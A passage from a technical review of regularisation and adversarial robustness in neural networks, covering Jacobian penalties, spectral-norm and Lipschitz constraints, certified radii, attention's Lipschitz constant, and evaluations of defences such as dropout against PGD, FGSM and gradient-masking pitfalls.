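(average loss) + (λ/2) × (average squared Frobenius norm of J)

to which they can add weight decay or dropout. The optimiser needs the derivative of this sum with respect to every weight. The penalty already consists of derivatives with respect to the input, so differentiating it produces mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a weight.

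A network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output computes f(x) = a·max(0, bx). When the unit is active, the derivative of f with respect to x is ab, and the penalty is (λ/2)a²b². The penalty's derivative with respect to a is λab², so the optimiser reduces the size of a. Because f is linear in x here, its second derivative with respect to x is zero, but its mixed derivative with respect to x and a is b. The penalty therefore works in ReLU networks even though they are linear in the input between the points where units switch on or off.

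In practice, automatic differentiation software makes two backward passes. The first computes the derivatives with respect to the input and records the operations used. The second differentiates through that record to get the derivatives with respect to the weights.

A backward pass starts from a single number, so one pass from a logit to the input gives only one row of the Jacobian J. Computing the exact penalty therefore takes C passes per batch, one for each class, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

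### Estimating the norm with random projections

Hoffman and colleagues replace the C passes with one by combining the logits at random:

1. For each image, draw C independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The result is a random direction v of length 1 in the space of logits.
2. Compute v·z, the sum of the logits weighted by the entries of v.
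3. Backpropagate from v·z to the input, which gives the vector Jᵀv.
4. Multiply the squared length of Jᵀv by C, and average over the batch.
5. Multiply by λ/2, add the result to the loss, and backpropagate to the weights.

The squares of the C entries of v add up to 1, so each square averages 1/C. The products of different entries average to zero. The squared length of Jᵀv therefore averages the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by C, and the factor C in step 4 cancels the division.

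For the matrix W, whose squared Frobenius norm is 12, the direction (1, 0) selects the first logit. Its gradient is (3, −1), with a squared length of 10, so the estimate is 2 × 10 = 20. The direction (0, 1) gives the gradient (−1, 1) and an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. The two estimates average to 12, as do those from any other pair of perpendicular directions. For example, (0.6, 0.8) gives 2.08 and (0.8, −0.6) gives 21.92.

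(The formula that Hoffman and colleagues print for the estimate omits the factor C, although their algorithm includes it. Without it the two estimates are 10 and 2, which average to 6. The omission amounts to dividing λ by C, so anyone who combined the printed formula with the published λ would train with a tenth of the intended penalty on ten classes.)

As the example shows, a single estimate can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For W the limit is 0.5 and the actual ratio is 0.44. With ten classes the limit is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be up to 1.22 times the true value. But each image has its own random direction, so the errors partly cancel within a batch. For 100 images with similar norms, the standard deviation of the average is at most about 12% of the true value.

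On MNIST with batches of 100, networks trained with one projection, three projections or the exact penalty had almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm throughout training. Training with one projection took about 1.3 times as long as training without the penalty. The largest increase in training time that Hoffman and colleagues observed was about twofold, for the residual network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

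### The first-order link to adversarial training

A penalty on the input gradient is closely related to adversarial training. Suppose that an attacker can move every coordinate of the input by at most ε. To first order, a perturbation e raises the loss by

g·e = Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ

Each term is at most ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum by setting eᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive and to −ε if it is negative. The largest increase is therefore

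ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

or ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient. The perturbation is the one used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced.

At (1, 1) in the two-by-two example, with the first class correct, g is (−0.477, 0.238) and its L1 norm is 0.715. With ε = 0.01, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.00715, and the actual increase is 0.00734. With ε = 0.1, it predicts 0.0715, but the loss rises by 0.0935 because the gradient grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls.

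Lyu and colleagues derived this penalty from the problem of minimising the loss under the worst perturbation within a limit. The type of limit determines which norm of g is penalised. If the Euclidean length of the perturbation is limited to ε, the worst perturbation points along g, and the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length of g. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited to ε, the worst perturbation changes only the most sensitive pixel, and the penalty is ε times the largest absolute entry of g. Lyu and colleagues preferred the Euclidean version because the L1 norm penalises gradients of the same Euclidean length differently depending on their direction.

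Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied the same result to training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. To first order this adds ε/2 times the corresponding gradient norm to the loss, so double backpropagation corresponds to training against attacks with a limited Euclidean distance. (The match is not exact, since Drucker and LeCun squared the length, which weakens the penalty on small gradients and strengthens it on large ones.)

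Adversarial training does not need explicit second derivatives. It treats the perturbation as fixed and differentiates the loss at the perturbed input with respect to the weights. To first order in the perturbation, this derivative is the weight gradient at the clean input plus the mixed second derivatives multiplied by the perturbation. The second term is the derivative of the penalty.

To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties and with adversarial training, over a range of strengths. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range. Each gradient penalty and the corresponding form of adversarial training gave nearly identical gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. It made little difference whether the penalty used the gradient's L1 norm or its Euclidean length, because the two were almost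 proportional across the trained networks. Training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps within the limit, gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. A strong cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a much worse trade-off.

This is good evidence for the link when the changes are too small to see, but it does not establish that the link holds for attacks many times larger, where the gradient can differ greatly between the original and perturbed images.

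The L1 norm also explains why larger images tend to be more vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that the effect of a perturbation on one linear unit grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, if the average size of the weights stays the same. But standard initialisation scales the weights in proportion to 1/√d, so the sum of their absolute values grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the L1 norm of the gradient grows at this rate for a wide class of ReLU networks before training. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information and multiplies √d by eight. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it, at which point accuracy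 began to fall.

### How far the penalty reduces sensitivity

Hoffman and colleagues repeated their MNIST comparison of regularisers on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and the average Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian.

| Regulariser | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
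| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty made the Jacobian norm 30 times smaller with almost no change in accuracy. Weight decay alone made it seven times smaller with practically no extra computation. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Hoffman and colleagues chose its strength for good accuracy on clean and noisy images but used standard values for dropout and weight decay.

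Hoffman and colleagues kept their MNIST settings for CIFAR-10, where the penalty reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the best accuracy but raised the Jacobian norm by 60%, so it does not dependably make the logits less sensitive to the input. This fits the derivation in the previous section, where dropout penalises hidden-layer sensitivity and does so less when predictions are confident, but Hoffman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

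Tests with perturbed images are more direct evidence of robustness, because the logits may have shrunk along with the Jacobian norm. On MNIST, the networks trained with the Jacobian penalty kept their accuracy best under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 more resistant to attacks but did not visibly improve its accuracy under noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network may already have been stable against noise, but they call the results preliminary and ran each setting only once.

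Further tests on the MNIST networks used PGD, in steps of 1/255 of the pixel range up to a total of 32/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The Jacobian penalty alone protected the networks better than adversarial training did, and combining the two was better still.

But the adversarial training in this comparison was very weak. It used a single FGSM step with a size drawn at random between 0 and 0.01. The PGD limit of 32/255 (about 0.125) is more than 12 times the largest training perturbation and 25 times the average one. The first-order argument implies that training with such small steps is roughly equivalent to a weak gradient penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen Jacobian penalty can beat weak adversarial training, but not how it compares with adversarial training at the strength of the attack.

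On CIFAR-10, adding the Jacobian penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks, but it still helped under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that PGD overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Any single attack can miss adversarial examples close to an image, a danger known as gradient masking.

Jakubovitz and Giryes found a further reason not to rely on the norm at clean images. On MNIST, adversarial training left the average norm there unchanged, at 0.141 compared with 0.140 without a defence. At images altered by an attack, however, it reduced the norm from 0.188 to 0.143. The Jacobian penalty reduced both, to 0.032 and 0.055. (These norms are on a different scale from those in the table, so only the comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.)

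### Generalisation and natural variation

Drucker and LeCun had expected lower sensitivity to improve accuracy on new data. Sokolić and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the Jacobian penalty with weight decay, after tuning both on a separate validation set. With 1,000 MNIST training images, a convolutional network reached 94.0% accuracy with weight decay and 96.0% with the penalty. With 50,000, the difference was only 0.25 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they added the penalty to a network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 training images and from 87.4% to 89.0% with 50,000.

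Sokolić and colleagues also tested the penalty on natural variation, which proved harder. They trained networks to recognise 81 hand gestures from depth images of six people. On new images of the same people, accuracy was 97.2% with weight decay and 97.5% with the penalty. On images of four other people, it fell to 45.1% with weight decay and 46.8% with the penalty.

Hoffman and colleagues found something similar when they tested their MNIST networks on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4% without a regulariser, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9% with dropout, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three. The penalty had reduced the Jacobian's norm far more than dropout or weight decay had, but it improved accuracy the least. Digits in another style may lie too far from the training digits in pixel space for a local penalty to help much.

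Novak and colleagues compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in only one setting to test how sensitivity relates to generalisation. The settings were true or random labels, training with or without shifted copies of the images, ReLUs or a nonlinearity that levels off at both ends, and updates from small batches or the full dataset. Changes that reduced the generalisation gap also consistently reduced the Jacobian norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* extends the relation to convolutional networks and reports that sensitivity predicts test loss even before training.

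These correlations do not establish that reducing the norm improves generalisation. The CIFAR-10 results in the table show the opposite pattern, since dropout raised both accuracy and the norm, while the Jacobian penalty lowered both. The two sets of results are compatible because Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits. They also caution against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect the correct answer to be stable under small changes to the input.

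Low sensitivity on the training images may not carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, the loss gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images. Some of this follows from the formula g = Jᵀ(p − y), since a network makes more mistakes on new images and confident mistakes have large gradients. Training past the point of lowest loss improved accuracy a little but made the networks considerably more vulnerable, so stopping early acted as a defence.

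## Weight decay, spectral norms and Lipschitz bounds

A Jacobian penalty acts only at the training inputs, and the network may be far more sensitive elsewhere. The weights are the same for every input, so limiting them limits sensitivity over the whole input space. However, the resulting bound has to cover the highest sensitivity the weights could produce, which may be much higher than the network's actual sensitivity at any input.

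### Weight decay in linear and deep models

In a linear model, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so weight decay is exactly a Jacobian penalty. With a second layer, the two penalties differ. For the one-unit network f(x) = a·max(0, bx) from the previous section, the Jacobian penalty is proportional to a²b² and weight decay to a² + b². Setting a = b = 1 gives the same function as a = 10, b = 0.1, but the sum of squares is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. Weight decay penalises an uneven split between the layers, even though the split has no effect on sensitivity.

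Weight decay also discourages steep functions less in deeper networks. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, doubling every weight makes the output 1,024 times as sensitive. The same doubling only quadruples the weight-decay penalty, whereas the Jacobian penalty would grow about a millionfold.

Weight decay can still help a good deal. For example, it reduced the digit classifier's average Jacobian norm sevenfold. But *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) estimated the range of outputs that small perturbations could produce, and found that standard training with regularisation does not necessarily keep that range small.

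### The product bound

Suppose that two inputs are a distance r apart. The first layer multiplies their difference by its weight matrix W₁, which stretches it by at most the spectral norm ‖W₁‖. Any constant that the layer adds is the same for both inputs and cancels. The ReLU cannot increase the distance, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. Repeating the argument for each of K layers gives

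Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

The bound also covers convolutional networks, because a convolution is a linear map.

Weight decay limits this product indirectly. A layer's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, and a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. If the squared weights of a K-layer fully connected network add up to S, its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most (S/K)^(K/2). For the ten-layer chain with every weight equal to 2, S is 40 and the bound is 4⁵ = 1,024, which equals the chain's actual Lipschitz constant.

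The product bound can be very loose. For example, suppose the first layer of a linear network is diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer is diag(0.1, 10). Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so the network computes the identity, which has a norm of 1. Ten such pairs in a row would still compute the identity, but the bound would be 10²⁰.

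If both layers are diag(10, 0.1) instead, the composite is diag(100, 0.01) and the bound of 100 is exact. The bound is exact only when each layer's most stretched direction feeds into the next layer's most stretched direction. The norms of the separate layers don't show whether it does.

### Controlling the spectral norm

The singular values of a weight matrix W are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of these. Computing every singular value at each training step is slow, so most methods estimate only the largest, using power iteration. The algorithm starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication by W and Wᵀ scales the part of v along each direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction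 with the largest singular value soon dominates. The length of Wv is then the estimate of the spectral norm.

For the two-by-two matrix W with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1), starting from v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 3.162. One round changes v to about (0.928, −0.371) and the estimate to 3.4140; the true norm is 3.4142. The estimate always approaches from below, since W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm.

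In 2017, Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed penalising the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix W directly. If v is the unit vector that W stretches most, and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv, the derivative of ½‖W‖² with respect to W is ‖W‖uvᵀ. A gradient descent step on this penalty shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks them all in proportion.

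*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods by how they change the singular values. The table shows their effect on diag(10, 0.1), with a strength of 0.1 for the first two methods and a target norm of 1 for the others.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result for 10 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step | Shrinks all in proportion | 9 and 0.09 |
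| Spectral-norm penalty, one step | Shrinks only the largest | 9 and 0.1 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides all by the largest | 1 and 0.01 |
| Spectral capping | Lowers those above the target | 1 and 0.1 |
| Orthogonalisation | Moves all to 1 | 1 and 1 |

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximate the last row. They add the penalty

(β/2) × (squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I)

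where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every singular value is 1. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show, one gradient step on it with β and the step size both ½ changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Starting from 10, the first step gives −485, so the weights have to be scaled down first. In training, only a few such steps per update are affordable, and the penalty also competes with the loss. The layers therefore end up close to orthogonal, without a strict guarantee.

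Raising the small singular values removes the slack in the product bound. A product of square orthogonal matrices has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so layers can no longer cancel each other as in the diagonal example. However, an orthogonal layer cannot suppress any direction of its input, an objection Miyato and colleagues raised in 2018 when they introduced spectral normalisation for image generators.

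Later methods enforce orthogonality exactly. One method computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. Another, used in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices and periodically corrects rounding and approximation errors.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

The lower bound on the margin in the first section divides the logits' distance from a tie by the largest spectral norm near the input, which is hard to find in a deep network. A bound L on the Lipschitz constant can take its place. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

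(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 L)

With a Lipschitz bound, one pass through the network is enough to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation of the input can change the prediction. Testing with a particular attack doesn't give this guarantee. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

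In the network that multiplies by diag(10, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 10), the input (3, 1) produces the logits (3, 1). The nearest input with tied logits is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.414. With the true Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 2/√2 = 1.414, which matches that distance exactly. The product bound of 100 gives a radius of only 0.014.

The radius also depends on the gap between the logits, so training has to widen that gap. One common loss subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so that the network still has to favour the correct class after the worst perturbation of length ε.

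Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a gap of 10.2 between its logits, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Certificates can also be wrong. Power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, so dividing by its estimate can make the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check of a widely known certification program that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were more adversarial examples within that distance than that result allows.

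For a long time, most certified networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1. They avoided attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

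A self-attention layer computes three vectors from each token's current vector, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, rescales the results, and converts them into weights with softmax. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. These weights depend on the input, whereas the weights in a linear layer are fixed after training.

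Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The reason is visible with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, t and −t, when each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. The first token's query is 0, so all its dot products are 0, it weights the three tokens equally, and its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards t, its weight on t rises and its weight on −t falls. At 0, the derivative of its output with respect to its own value is

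1/3 + (variance of the three tokens) = (1 + 2t²)/3

The derivative is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. When t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 58. Since t has no upper limit, the derivative is unbounded.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a Lipschitz bound for attention on unbounded inputs matters little in practice, because a language model has a finite, and therefore bounded, set of possible inputs. Attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set, but the constant may still be too large to be useful. Kim and colleagues add that the range of inputs to each attention layer depends on the layers before it, which makes a tight bound hard to derive.

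Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds for bounded inputs grow with both text length and vector size. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) show that without normalisation the Jacobian of attention can grow with the square of the input's size, as t² does in the example. Normalising the inputs to the queries and keys reduces this to linear growth. In their tests, it also stopped a GPT-2 model from diverging during training, which was their main concern.

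Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same weights to compute both. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for inputs of any magnitude, although the bound still grows with the length of the text. They trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank with a fixed learning rate. The best test loss was 1.017 with standard attention, 1.008 with L2 attention, and 1.029 when they also divided each L2 attention layer by its bound. The two L2 models needed 12 and 16 layers to reach these losses, compared with 8 for standard attention, but standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers. The experiments examined accuracy and training stability, not robustness to perturbed text.

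### Transformers with enforced bounds

A bound for a whole transformer must also cover the residual connections, which normally add each block's input to its output. Even if a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and after 24 such blocks the bound is nearly 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, with weight 1/N on the block's output and (N − 1)/N on its input, where N is the number of layers. They also scaled down the dot products in attention, removed layer normalisation, and constrained the weight matrices after every training step.

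Each update from the Muon optimiser has a known maximum spectral norm, equal to the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a weight matrix with spectral norm w has a norm of at most (1 − λη)w + η after one step. If w starts below 1/λ, it can't rise above that value, so a weight decay of 0.1 keeps every layer's norm at or below 10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses nearly the same limit to bound a whole network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the bounds for its layers. But this product still grows rapidly with depth, reaching 10¹² for twelve layers with a norm of 10.

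At small scale, the constraint did little harm to performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline that may not have been well tuned.

The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and perplexity is calculated from the reported loss.

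| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 26.6 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 156 |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 35.4 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 26.6 |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half the baseline's accuracy. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee because any radius computed from it would be far smaller than a rounding error. The model's actual sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, but activation size does not measure sensitivity.

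Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As attacks grew larger, the network with the lower bound kept its accuracy longer. They report no such test for the language models, so it is unknown whether the constraint made those models less sensitive to input changes.

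Work on certified vision transformers has partly avoided the problem by replacing attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), for example, builds on a design that shifts features between neighbouring positions. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They do describe a method that bounds a text classifier's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance, so the certified radius is a number of edits to the text.

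Recent work on weight norms in language-model training mostly aims at stability and speed. *Musec* (2026) reports that spectral norms reached 300 to 400 in a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon, but stayed below 10 when the optimiser clipped the singular values of its updates. The optimiser in *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) lets weight norms grow slowly. In long training runs, it reached a lower perplexity than MuonH, a related method that controls the norms more strictly.

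## What the regularisers achieve in image classifiers under attack

A small Jacobian or input gradient at the clean image doesn't guarantee that a network will withstand an attacker who searches further away for the worst perturbation within some limit. Researchers therefore test the network by attacking it. But an attack that doesn't suit the defence can fail even when adversarial examples exist very close to the image.

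### How an iterative attack works

PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss the most. With a limit of 8/255 of the pixel range, it might proceed as follows:

1. Start at the clean image or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel value is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
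5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more.

FGSM takes a single step, so it relies entirely on the gradient at the clean image. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) compared it with a two-step attack on ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, one step reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 56.4%, and two smaller steps reduced it to 50.1%.

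Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a better attack may succeed on images where the tested attack failed.

Most of the tests below assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and how the defence works. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes.

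### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though misclassified inputs remain nearby. For example, multiplying the two-by-two model W from the first section by 100 changes the logits at (1, 1) from (2, 0) to (200, 0) but leaves the margin at 0.447. The probability of the second class becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the first class is correct, the computed input gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. The Carlini–Wagner attack still works because it follows the gradient of the gap between the logits instead of the loss.

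A penalty on the input gradient can make this problem worse, because greater confidence in correct predictions lowers the penalty.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Only 0.25% of the photographs survived a ten-step PGD attack. The L1 norm of the input gradient averaged 0.030 on the photographs that survived and 3,021 on the rest. Accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some that don't use gradients, so the photographs with tiny gradients were vulnerable too.

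Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. Some contained a step with no useful derivative, some made random choices, and some used such long computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

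One of the broken defences replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, through which gradients can't pass. The original attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as designed when computing the output but replaced the jumps in the encoding with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy at the same limit.

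Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack that can't see the gradients works better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

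They warn that these signs may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not rely on gradient masking. Their main concern is defences that inject random noise into the network.

### Networks trained with dropout

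Dhillon and colleagues trained ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 with several dropout rates and attacked them with FGSM. The models behaved much like the ordinary network and were no more robust, whether dropout was on or off during the test. FGSM is a weak attack, which makes the negative result more convincing, because a stronger attack could only have reduced accuracy further.

Dhillon and colleagues suspect that dropout training makes the network compute a similar function under every mask. If so, a perturbation that fools the network under one mask is likely to fool it under the others.

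They also added Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of a trained network, or multiplied them by random factors. For most perturbation sizes, the results were worse than without noise. They did not train with this noise, so the results don't show whether doing so would help.

A weak attack can also make dropout look better than it is. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that training with dropout cut the success rate of FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 32.48% to 15.87%. But on MNIST, the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time against a network trained with dropout.

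Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, modified dropout to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape. Their method, InfoDrop, removes activations more often if they come from patches that resemble their surroundings, such as flat areas and repeated textures. Edges and corners are more distinctive, so their activations are more likely to remain. After training with InfoDrop, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the network without it, so randomness at test time can't explain the results.

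The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
| InfoDrop | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 86.62% | 82.03% | 77.44% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial training and InfoDrop | 86.50% | 82.06% | 77.41% | 43.19% |

InfoDrop helped a little against very small perturbations but gave almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255. Its effect on accuracy under random corruption was also mixed. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 69.6% but reduced accuracy under defocus blur from 66.0% to 62.5%.

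### Dropout at test time

If dropout stays on at test time, the attacker doesn't know which units will be dropped when the network classifies the image. The gradient also changes with the set of dropped units, so a gradient computed with one set may point the attack in the wrong direction.

An attacker can overcome the randomness of dropout masks by averaging the gradient over many of them. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel follows a Gaussian distribution across masks, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. One mask then gives the wrong sign 37% of the time, an average over 10 masks 15% of the time, and an average over 100 masks 0.04% of the time. The randomness therefore slows the attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

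Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, a relative of dropout for networks that are already trained. In each layer, the algorithm repeatedly draws activations at random, with probability proportional to their magnitude. It zeroes the activations it never draws and divides the rest by their probability of being kept. Because it is more likely to keep large activations, pruning reduces clean accuracy less than dropout would in a network trained without dropout.

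Dhillon and colleagues tested their pruning defence with an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. Accuracy was 83.3% on clean images and 76.7% at a perturbation limit of 4 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 31.0% for the original network. But perturbations computed on the original network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attack that ignored the defence was thus more effective than one that took it into account, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterative attacks on the pruned network are noisier and take more computation.

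Athalye and colleagues also averaged over ten draws, but their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at nearly the same limit, 0.015, and to 0% at 0.031. They had corrected a numerical problem, in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Their attacks also generally ran for at least 100 steps, whereas the attack by Dhillon and colleagues took only four steps at a limit of 4. (Athalye and colleagues write that the original evaluation used only single-step attacks, but the paper on pruning does include this iterative one.)

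Wang and colleagues proposed defensive dropout, which keeps ordinary dropout on at test time in one of the last layers. On MNIST, with a dropout rate of 0.3 in training and 0.5 in testing, it cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 13.89% and reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%, compared with 77.78% for activation pruning.

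These figures are poor evidence of robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it could in principle turn a 3 into a clear picture of a 7. The defended network would almost always classify that picture as a 7, because its clean accuracy was still high. An attack with a success rate of 13.89% must therefore have missed many adversarial examples.

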